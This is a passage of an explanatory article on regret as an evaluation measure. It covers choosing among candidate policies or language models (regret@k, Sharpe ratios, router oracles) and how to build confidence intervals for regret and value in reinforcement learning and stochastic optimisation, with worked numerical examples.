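In one of their own experiments, Jordan and colleagues used a grid of four rooms with a small reward ten steps from the start and a larger one 17 steps away. The grid is small enough to compute the optimal value of every state, which gave them the exact comparator that Atari lacks. They ran each method 100 times and measured both its return from the start and the distance between its values and the optimal ones across all states. Methods that sometimes began an episode in a rarely visited state learned good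 behaviour over much more of the grid. None of the methods came close to the optimal values, which suggested a follow-up experiment on how the algorithms adjust their estimates. A four-room grid can't show that an idea will work on a real robot, and Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks for checking whether a result holds outside a controlled experiment.

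## Choosing among candidate policies or models

People who need a working policy usually pick one from a list. A robotics team may have trained 50 controllers with different settings, and a software company can send each job to any of several language models. Nobody knows the optimal policy in such cases, so regret compares the chosen policy with the best candidate on the list. A policy can therefore have low regret and still perform poorly if all the candidates are poor.

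### Regret@k

Choosing is hardest when trying out candidates is slow or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, policies are trained on a fixed log of past decisions, such as hospital records, and their values also have to be estimated from a log. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, varying the algorithm and its settings, and tested how well such estimates identify the good policies.

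Suppose a team can test k candidates in the real environment. It tests the k with the highest estimates, measures their values reliably and keeps the best. Then

regret@k = value of the best candidate − value of the best of the k tested.

For example, let five policies have true values of 90 (A), 80 (B), 70 (C), 40 (D) and 10 (E), and let the estimates rank them C, B, D, A, E:

| k | Policies tested | Regret@k | Scaled regret@k | Expected regret@k if chosen at random |
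|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 20 | 0.25 | 32 |
| 2 | C, B | 10 | 0.125 | 12 |
| 3 | C, B, D | 10 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 4 | C, B, D, A | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Scaled regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst candidates, which is 80 here. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which gives 0.25 for picking C alone. Paine and colleagues divide by the best candidate's value instead, which gives 0.22. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) subtracts the scaled regret from 1 so that higher is better, which gives 0.75.

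Scaling by the gap makes the score depend on the worst candidate, even though nobody would use it. Adding a policy worth −310 would widen the gap to 400 and cut the scaled regret of picking C from 0.25 to 0.05. On one task, this shrinks every selection method's score by the same factor without changing their ranking, but the task then counts for less in an average over several tasks.

Choosing three policies by their estimates does worse than choosing three at random, because one of the three tests goes to D. A fair baseline for regret@k is therefore a random choice of k candidates. Paine and colleagues instead compared regret@5 with the regret of a single policy of median value. This baseline is easy to beat, because five policies picked at random include at least one above the median about 97% of the time.

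However, their better results beat this baseline by a wide margin. Regret@5 was often close to zero for two algorithms that keep a policy near the logged behaviour. A third algorithm, D4PG, doesn't do this, and its policies were harder to judge. On simulated humanoids, the value estimates from D4PG's own training made its policies look the best when they were the worst.

Liu and colleagues set a harder test, with k = 1 and random choice as the baseline. On the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, no method they tried consistently beat random choice across five seeds. They also proved that, in the worst case, choosing a policy from logged data takes about as much data as estimating a policy's value. The proof turns any reliable selection method into a way of estimating value:

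1. Offer the method a choice between the policy and a fixed payment.
2. If it picks the policy, raise the payment. If it picks the payment, lower it.
3. Repeat, halving the range each time. The payment at which the choice flips is approximately the policy's value.

Without further assumptions, the number of logged episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Matching k to the testing budget

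Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that k should be the number of policies the user can test, and that researchers should report results for a range of k because this number varies between users. A website might test 20 policies on its visitors, while a hospital might test one.

They illustrate this with published results for a simulated hopping robot, assuming the user picks policies to test at random. With one test, behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions, has an expected score of 1,794, against 1,773 for an algorithm called CQL, a lead too small to mean much. With three tests, the expected best scores are 2,179 and 2,072. With 30 tests, CQL reaches 2,832, and a paper reporting only the best result would show it far ahead. But behavioural cloning had only three settings to try, so it couldn't improve after the third test.

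The budget also affects how to judge a ranking. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compare two rankings of ten candidates. The first puts the best five in reverse order and the rest in the right order, and its rank correlation with the true ranking is 0.76. The second puts the best two first and the remaining eight in reverse order, and its correlation is −0.02. A user who can test only one policy gets the fifth-best policy from the first ranking and the best policy from the second.

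Uncertain candidates become more attractive when the user can test more than one. Suppose policy A is certainly worth 60, B is certainly worth 59, and C is worth 90 or 30 with equal chance. Testing A and B and keeping the better one yields 60, while doing the same with A and C yields 90 or 60 with equal chance, an average of 75. Ranking policies by the lower end of a confidence interval would put C last. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* that ranking by such lower bounds doesn't always reduce regret@k. They instead propose drawing many plausible sets of values for the candidates and choosing the ranking that scores best on average, using whichever measure the user cares about.

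### The harm done by testing

If C turns out to be worth 30, the patients or customers it was tested on will have had worse outcomes. Regret@k leaves this out because it counts only the best policy tested. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their approach has limited use where testing is risky.

Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct an example with two methods of estimating value from a log. Both have a regret@1 of zero, and their average errors and rank correlations are also the same. But one underrates some good policies, while the other overrates some bad ones and so sends them to be tested. To distinguish the two methods, Kiyohara and colleagues borrow a ratio that investors use to compare portfolios:

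SharpeRatio@k = (value of the best policy tested − value of the current policy) / standard deviation of the k tested policies' values.

The current policy is the one that produced the log. In the five-policy example, suppose this is D, which has a value of 40. Testing C, B and D gives a ratio of (80 − 40)/17.0, or 2.4. Testing C, B and E instead also gives a regret@3 of 10, but E's value of 10 raises the standard deviation to 30.9 and lowers the ratio to 1.3.

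Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimation methods on seven control tasks, with ten seeds per task and ten candidate policies per trial. The best method by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by normalised regret@1 in 59 of the 70 trials. Two random picks from the five methods would differ in about 56, so the two measures' results were almost unrelated here. Some of the disagreement may come from the number of policies each measure uses rather than from risk, since SharpeRatio@5 uses five and regret@1 uses one.

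The disagreement also doesn't show that the Sharpe ratio is the better guide, because standard deviation counts an unusually good policy as risk. With a current policy worth 40, testing policies worth 90, 50 and 50 gives a ratio of 2.7, while testing policies worth 60, 58 and 56 gives 12.2. No policy in either set is worse than the current one, and the set with the much lower ratio leads to a policy worth 90 instead of 60. At k = 1 the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined. Kiyohara and colleagues also plot the best value, the standard deviation and the value of the policy ranked k-th separately, and these plots are easier to interpret. For one method on the MountainCar task, they show bad policies ranked below third, even though the method had the best regret@1.

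### Equal regret at very different success rates

Any choice from a list of equally bad candidates has zero regret, as does any choice between two of Robbins's coins that land heads equally rarely. Scaled regret is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, found a related problem in tests of how language-model agents recover from mistakes. In these tests, evaluators restore an agent to a saved point in a failed task and try several recovery actions, such as retrying or handing the task to another agent. Some evaluators then check whether separate batches of runs agree on the best action, keeping any ties, and treat high agreement as a sign that the action really is better.

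Xu and colleagues proved that a record of winners isn't enough to determine how often the actions succeed. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and each runs once per round. The better action alone succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of rounds, the worse one alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, and they tie in the other 74%. These percentages are the same if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Which action has more successes so far depends only on the rounds where they don't tie, so each possible sequence of winners has the same probability in both cases. Regret is also the same for the same choices, since choosing the worse action adds 0.1 to regret each time in either case.

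The experiment used 12 failed tasks, three recovery actions and three versions of GPT-5.6, with eight runs of each combination. For the version called Luna, two batches with one run per action agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further runs. The batches agreed only when every action had failed in both, so all three tied for best. Agreement can be this high simply because success is rare. If each of the three actions works 2% of the time, all six runs in a pair of batches fail with probability 0.98⁶, or 89%.

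The study measured agreement. Regret would have been just as uninformative, because it can't exceed the success rate of the best action and is therefore small whenever every action nearly always fails. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model didn't follow the test's protocol, and those runs counted as failures.

Choosing models and actions by agreement led to success in 1.3% of further runs, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average outcome. Agreement can also fall without any loss of quality. In a separate set of planning tasks, increasing the runs per action from one to four broke ties and so lowered agreement for the version called Terra from 40% to 8%, but its success rate stayed at about 76%.

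One more number resolves the ambiguity. If the two actions' success rates differ by 0.1 and average 0.15, the rates must be 0.2 and 0.1. Similarly, readers can calculate the chosen policy's value if a report gives both its regret and the comparator's value.

### Routing tasks to language models

A router is a program that decides which language model should handle each incoming task. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested routers on 2,919 coding tasks with eight models to choose from. They first recorded about one response from every model to every task. Their comparator, which they call the oracle, chooses in hindsight, picking the model with the best recorded result on each task.

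An oracle that picks the best model for each task in hindsight benefits partly from luck. Suppose two models each solve any given task half the time, independently of each other. The oracle fails only when both models fail, so its expected score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each model has an expected score of 0.5 and therefore a regret of 0.25, but no router could do better than 0.5 in expectation. With eight such models, the oracle's expected score would be 0.996 and the regret would be almost 0.5.

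Repeating the runs helps to separate luck from skill. An evaluator can pick the best model for each task from one set of responses and score it on a fresh set. In the example, this comparator would score 0.5 on average, and the spurious regret would disappear. In general, the recorded maximum overestimates, on average, the score of an ideal router that knew each model's chance of success on every task. The fresh score underestimates it if anything, because the evaluator may pick the wrong model based on one response.

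The same bias affects regret@k. Suppose 256 robot controllers all succeed half the time, and an evaluator tests each for 100 episodes, the number Paine and colleagues used. The best observed success rate will be about 64%, so a typical controller will appear to have a regret of 0.14 when its true regret is zero. The evaluator could correct this by testing the apparent winner again on fresh episodes.

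The bias doesn't change how mean regret ranks routers, but it affects how much they seem able to improve. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the oracle scored 57.0%, their router, ACRouter, scored 50.0%, and always using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.8%. They attribute much of the gap between routers and the oracle to missing information. Giving a language-model router each model's average score by type of task raised the router's score from 41.4% to 47.7%, which is good evidence for this. But no information would close the part of the gap that comes from lucky responses, and the size of that part can't be measured with only one response per model.

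The paper's score and regret columns also use different rewards, so they could rank routers differently. The score is the average result, while regret is based on the result minus 0.1 for every dollar spent. On the 2,919 tasks, the cost term accounts for only about 0.6 of ACRouter's total regret of 205.5. It matters more in a second test, on longer programming jobs, where always using Opus solved 57.1% of tasks for $89, with a regret of 26.7, and a small trained router solved 55.4% for $75, with a regret of 27.2. Both columns rank every router in the same order, but a penalty of 0.15 per dollar would have put the small router ahead of Opus on regret. The paper reports 176 tasks for this test, though its percentages and regrets fit 112.

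ACRouter had the lowest regret in the second test, at 17.0, and solved 62.5% of the tasks for $53. A later run of GPT-5.4 alone on the same tasks solved 75.0% for $41. Zhou and colleagues report that run separately and did not update the oracle's earlier score of 75.9%. Sending every task to GPT-5.4 would therefore have solved more tasks than ACRouter for less money.

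## Confidence intervals for regret and for objective value

What a confidence interval covers depends on which parts of the experiment would change if someone repeated it. Objective value has three sources of variation, and regret can have a fourth:

- The training seed fixes a policy's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
- Evaluation episodes vary, because the same trained policy can succeed once and fail the next time.
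- The instances in a test set are often a sample from a larger range of problems.
- The comparator adds its own error to regret if its value is an estimate.

### What one seed can't reveal

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket and tested every policy on the same ten placements of the balls. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, the results differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Chance alone could produce this difference, since two sets of ten fair coin tosses differ by 1.8 heads on average.

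Trained on 100 demonstrations, a method called ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes, ten for each of four training seeds. Running more episodes with the same four policies would estimate their success rates more precisely. Estimating how results vary between training runs would require more seeds, and estimating how the arm performs at new placements would require testing more than the original ten.

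Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that rat only. Suppose the true values of trained policies have a standard deviation of σ₁ between seeds, and a single policy's returns have a standard deviation of σ₂ between episodes. With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall mean is

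√( σ₁²/S + σ₂²/(S × E) ).

If the standard deviation is 5 between seeds (σ₁) and 20 between episodes within a seed (σ₂), the mean of 1,000 episodes from one seed has a standard error of 5.04. Calculating the standard error from the spread of those episodes gives only 0.63, because a single seed contains no information about σ₁. Ten seeds with 100 episodes each use the same number of episodes and reduce the true standard error to 1.70. Averaging the episodes for each seed and treating the ten averages as the data gives the right interval.

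Results from one seed can be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an effect on behaviour, called the dependence gap, for policies trained with the same objective and three different seeds. The gap was statistically significant in every run, but its values were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each test correctly showed that one particular policy had a gap. For the training method, a t-interval from the three values runs from −0.20 to 0.26, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

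One seed is enough for some measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, accepts a single seed for measuring computing speed over repeated batches, but not for claiming a two-point gain in accuracy or that a method is stable across runs. This is sensible, since a program's speed usually depends little on its seed. The guide is less convincing when it suggests that a small spread within one trial can show that variation between seeds must be small. The quantities σ₁ and σ₂ in the formula above are separate, and either can be large when the other is small.

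Results can also depend on when training stops. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to treat a simulated patient, who starts to recover if the agent visits certain gene sites in the right order. They tested each agent 501 times during training. Over the last 20 tests, 39 of the 50 seeds of one DQN agent fell at least once from triggering recovery in at least 90% of episodes to triggering it in 20% or less. They therefore scored each seed by a running average of its recent tests.

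### Removing evaluation noise

In small problems, a computer can calculate a policy's value without running any episodes. For a fixed policy, the value of each state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward for the next step, P(s, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them together gives the exact values.

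Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for each step and has a 10% chance of falling after each one, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The average of 100 simulated episodes would estimate this value with a standard error of 0.27.

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, built a benchmark called Colosseum that similarly computes expected regret exactly. They ran each algorithm with 20 seeds. The remaining variation comes from what happened during learning, and it can still be large. On one maze problem, UCRL2, an algorithm that extends upper confidence bounds to problems with many states, had a mean normalised regret of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.47. This is about the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Roughly two-thirds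 of the runs must therefore have scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, with hardly any near the mean.

### Which interval is wider

Write V for the value a policy obtains and V\* for the optimum. On a single task with a known optimum, V\* is a constant, so Var(V\* − V) = Var(V) and the two intervals have the same width. In a traffic-light task, Corazza and colleagues' method TCIRL had a mean return of 64.2 over 50 seeds, with a 95% interval from 63.9 to 64.5. They computed a return of 68.3 for an optimal policy, so TCIRL's regret is 4.1, with an interval from 3.8 to 4.4. (That policy is optimal for discounted rewards and the returns are undiscounted, so a slightly higher return may be possible.)

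Neither interval accounts for all the evaluation noise. Every seed faced the same 50 evaluation episodes, so if those episodes happened to have light traffic, all 50 scores would be too high. Resampling the training seeds doesn't reveal this shared error. The error matters little when comparing two policies that faced the same episodes, but more when comparing either one with the exact figure of 68.3.

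When the instances are a random sample from a larger population, their optima vary as well, and

Var(V\* − V) = Var(V\*) + Var(V) − 2 Cov(V\*, V).

This is smaller than Var(V) exactly when Cov(V\*, V) > Var(V\*)/2. Dividing the covariance by Var(V\*) gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts V from V\*. Regret therefore has the narrower interval when each extra point of optimum comes with more than half a point of extra value. Most competent policies meet this condition easily, as in this example with five instances:

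| | Results on the five instances | Mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | |
| Value | 9, 18, 28, 37, 46 | 27.6 ± 18.3 |
| Regret | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 ± 1.4 |

With five observations, the t-value for a 95% confidence interval is 2.776. The mean objective value has a standard error of 6.58, so its margin of error is 18.3. Mean regret has a standard error of only 0.51, so its margin of error is 1.4. The same standard error follows from the variances of V\* and V, which are 250 and 216.3, and their covariance, which is 232.5. The variance of regret is 250 + 216.3 − 2(232.5) = 1.3, and √(1.3/5) = 0.51. The slope of the regression of V on V\* is 232.5/250 = 0.93.

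The value interval is wide because the instances differ so much, not because the policy is erratic. If these five instances are the whole test set, sampling error comes only from variation between repeated runs, not from differences between instances, so the intervals for value and regret would again have equal width.

A narrow regret interval can also improve the estimate of value if the population's average optimum is known. Suppose that average is 33, which means the five sampled instances happened to have low optima. The policy's mean value over the population is 33 − 2.4 = 30.6, with a margin of 1.4 instead of 18.3. This is useful for problems such as route planning, where computing thousands of optima may be cheaper than driving thousands of routes.

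The opposite happens when a policy obtains about the same value on every instance. If it obtains 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 on the same instances, its mean value is 10 ± 0.9 but its mean regret is 20 ± 19.3. The value hardly changes with the optimum, so subtracting it from the optimum adds variation.

### Comparing two policies

The condition on the covariance no longer matters when two policies face the same instances. On each one,

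(V\* − V_A) − (V\* − V_B) = V_B − V_A.

Subtracting one policy's regret from another's cancels the optimum, so the confidence interval for the difference is the same as for objective value, apart from its sign. If policy A is the one in the table and policy B obtains values of 8, 18, 27, 35 and 44, A's lead is 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2 points in both value and regret.

| How one calculates A's lead | From values | From regrets |
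|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as independent samples | 1.2 ± 21.0 | 1.2 ± 2.2 |
| Taking the difference on each instance | 1.2 ± 1.0 | 1.2 ± 1.0 |

Regret looks far more sensitive in the first row because both intervals there ignore that A and B faced the same instances. Subtracting the optimum removes most of the variation between instances, and subtracting B's score from A's on each instance removes it directly. Researchers who don't know the optimum therefore lose no precision when they compare policies, provided they use the same instances and analyse the differences.

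### Percentages from the same two scores

If one policy scores 95 out of 100 and another scores 97, the second obtains 2% more value and has 40% less regret. Suppose the score of 95 is exact and the interval for the difference is 2 ± 1.5. The gain in value is then between 0.5% and 3.7%, and the reduction in regret is between 10% and 70%. Both margins are three-quarters of the estimate. If the interval for the difference included zero, the intervals for both percentages would too, so the larger percentage isn't stronger evidence that the second policy is better.

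The percentage reduction in regret depends more on the comparator than the percentage gain in value does. Raising the score from 95 to 97 reduces regret by 40% if the best possible score is 100, but by only 20% if it is 105. The gain in value is about 2% in both cases. The regret percentage is also more sensitive to error in the baseline, because an error of one point changes a value of 95 by about 1% but a regret of 5 by 20%. If the baseline's regret could be zero, no percentage reduction is meaningful.

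Dividing regret by a small range can also make a trivial difference look serious. Kurbucz (2026), in *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, expresses regret as a percentage of the gap between the average random decision and the best known one. In a maintenance-planning problem, random decisions cost on average only 2% more than the best known one, so a normalised regret of 20% meant a cost difference of about 0.4%.

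Which percentage is better depends on what a point is worth, as does the weighting of instances. If each missing point is a crashed vehicle, the important change is the drop from five crashes to three.

### Paired seeds

Two algorithms can share training seeds as well as instances. For each of 50 seeds, Corazza and colleagues started every method from the same state of the random number generator, and they then averaged the 50 differences between methods. In the traffic task, TCIRL's average return was 0.1 lower than that of an agent that knew the hidden rule from the start, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.2 for the difference. Treating the two sets of runs as independent would give a margin of about 0.4 instead of 0.3. The published figures are rounded to one decimal place, so pairing narrowed the interval only slightly at best.

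Pairing helps when a seed that is good for one algorithm is also good for the other. If the scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ across seeds, then

paired standard error = independent standard error × √(1 − ρ).

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) found very high correlations between runs that shared a seed in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes. Sharma trained the government with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. When the objectives were growth and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired confidence interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval from an increase of 0.018 to a reduction of 0.097. The correlation was 0.96, so matching the paired precision with independent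 seeds would take roughly 27 times as many runs.

Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding a basic income seldom changes which one. If so, comparing runs with the same seed removes most of the variation caused by differences between regimes. Other algorithms may have no similar outcome in common when run with the same seed. If one of them draws an extra random number at the start, every later draw may serve a different purpose, and their results may be uncorrelated.

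A negative correlation makes the paired estimate less precise. At ρ = −0.5, its standard error is 22% larger than with independent seeds. Sharma's claim that pairing does no harm when the correlation is zero holds for the standard error but not for a t-interval from a few runs. With five seeds per algorithm, the paired analysis uses five differences and a multiplier of 2.776, while the independent analysis uses ten scores and a multiplier of 2.306. Pairing therefore narrows the typical interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3.

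### Common evaluation draws and negative regret

Evaluators can also test the policy and the comparator on the same random events. Kurbucz did this for decisions such as how much stock to order, scoring each chosen decision and a reference decision on the same 20,000 or 100,000 simulated outcomes. High simulated demand affected both costs, so much of its effect cancelled in the difference between them.

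Some noise remains, so measured regret can fall below zero. On two of Kurbucz's benchmarks, this happened in 7% to 25% of each method's runs. True regret against an optimal decision can't be negative, but a nearly optimal decision can beat the reference on a particular sample. If its true regret is 0.2 and the paired difference has a standard error of 0.2, it will beat the reference about 16% of the time. The reference may also be slightly suboptimal, since Kurbucz found it by numerical search.

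Negative regret estimates should stay in the data, because replacing them with zero biases the mean upwards. If every decision is optimal and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average after replacement will be about 0.08 instead of zero. A large number of negative estimates also suggests that the remaining differences are mostly noise.

### When the optimum is an estimate

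If the comparator and the policy's value come from separate samples, their variances add:

standard error of regret = √( (standard error of optimum)² + (standard error of value)² ).

*A stochastic programming approach for the scheduling of medical interpreting service* (2025) uses this formula to judge hospital schedules when demand is uncertain. A typical procedure for a problem with costs has three steps:

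1. Draw a sample of possible futures, find the decision with the lowest average cost on that sample, and record the cost. Repeat with new samples and average the results to estimate the optimum.
2. Score the decision under test on a separate, larger sample.
3. Subtract the estimated optimum from that score and combine the two standard errors.

Suppose the decision's estimated cost is 52, with a standard error of 0.8, and the estimated optimum is 48, with a standard error of 0.6. The estimated regret is 4, with a standard error of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4 ± 2.0. Ignoring the error in the estimated optimum would understate the margin as about 1.6. Scoring the decision on more futures can't bring the margin below about 1.2, because the error in the estimated optimum would remain.

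Step 1 is also biased. Each solution fits its own sample, so the estimated optimum is too low on average and the estimated regret tends to be too large. The estimated regret can still be negative in a particular experiment, as *Approximate Resolution of Stochastic Choice-based Discrete Planning* (2024) notes, especially when the decision is nearly optimal and step 1 has few repetitions.

A confidence interval based on few repetitions calls for a t-value, which *Combined Stochastic Optimization of Frequency Control and Self-Consumption with a Battery* (2017) uses. With ten repetitions, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96.

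When an evaluator solves only one sampled problem, the interval for the optimum must come from the spread of costs within that sample. *Statistical Inference for Scenario-Based Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the usual bell-curve interval requires a single best solution. If two solutions are equally good, the estimate is the lower of their two noisy sample costs, which doesn't follow a bell curve. The paper instead solves many smaller problems, each using a subset of the sampled futures, and bases the interval on how much the answers vary.

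Subtracting one policy's regret from another's cancels any error in the comparator's estimated value, provided both regrets use the same estimate. The error therefore matters only for claims about how close a policy is to optimal.

### What a results table should state

For policies A and B above, a complete table could look like this:

| | Policy A | Policy B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 27.6 ± 18.3 | 26.4 ± 17.5 | 1.2 ± 1.0 |
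| Mean regret | 2.4 ± 1.4 | 3.6 ± 2.3 | −1.2 ± 1.0 |

A caption for a comparison of policies might read: "Results are in points, and higher value is better. We evaluated one trained policy of each kind on the same five randomly drawn instances. Values and optima are exact. Margins are 95% t-intervals over instances and don't account for variation across training seeds. Differences between policies are paired by instance."

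The last column shows which policy is better. Without it, a reader might conclude from the two heavily overlapping value intervals that the experiment showed nothing. The caption also makes clear that another training run of either policy could change the result. If the experiment had used several seeds or simulated episodes, the caption would need to give the number of each and the rule for choosing which saved version of a policy to test. If the optimum were an estimate, the caption would need to include the estimation method and whether the regret margins account for the estimate's error.

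Authors also need to define "±". *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that a standard deviation and a confidence interval measure different things, and that a paper may need both. Its formula uses a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. With five runs, that interval would contain the true mean only about 88% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed.

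The most useful addition is a file with the score for every seed and instance, along with the optimum where it is known. Readers can quickly calculate the paired margin of 1.0 from the ten scores, but not from the separate intervals for A and B, because it depends on how the scores of A and B vary together.
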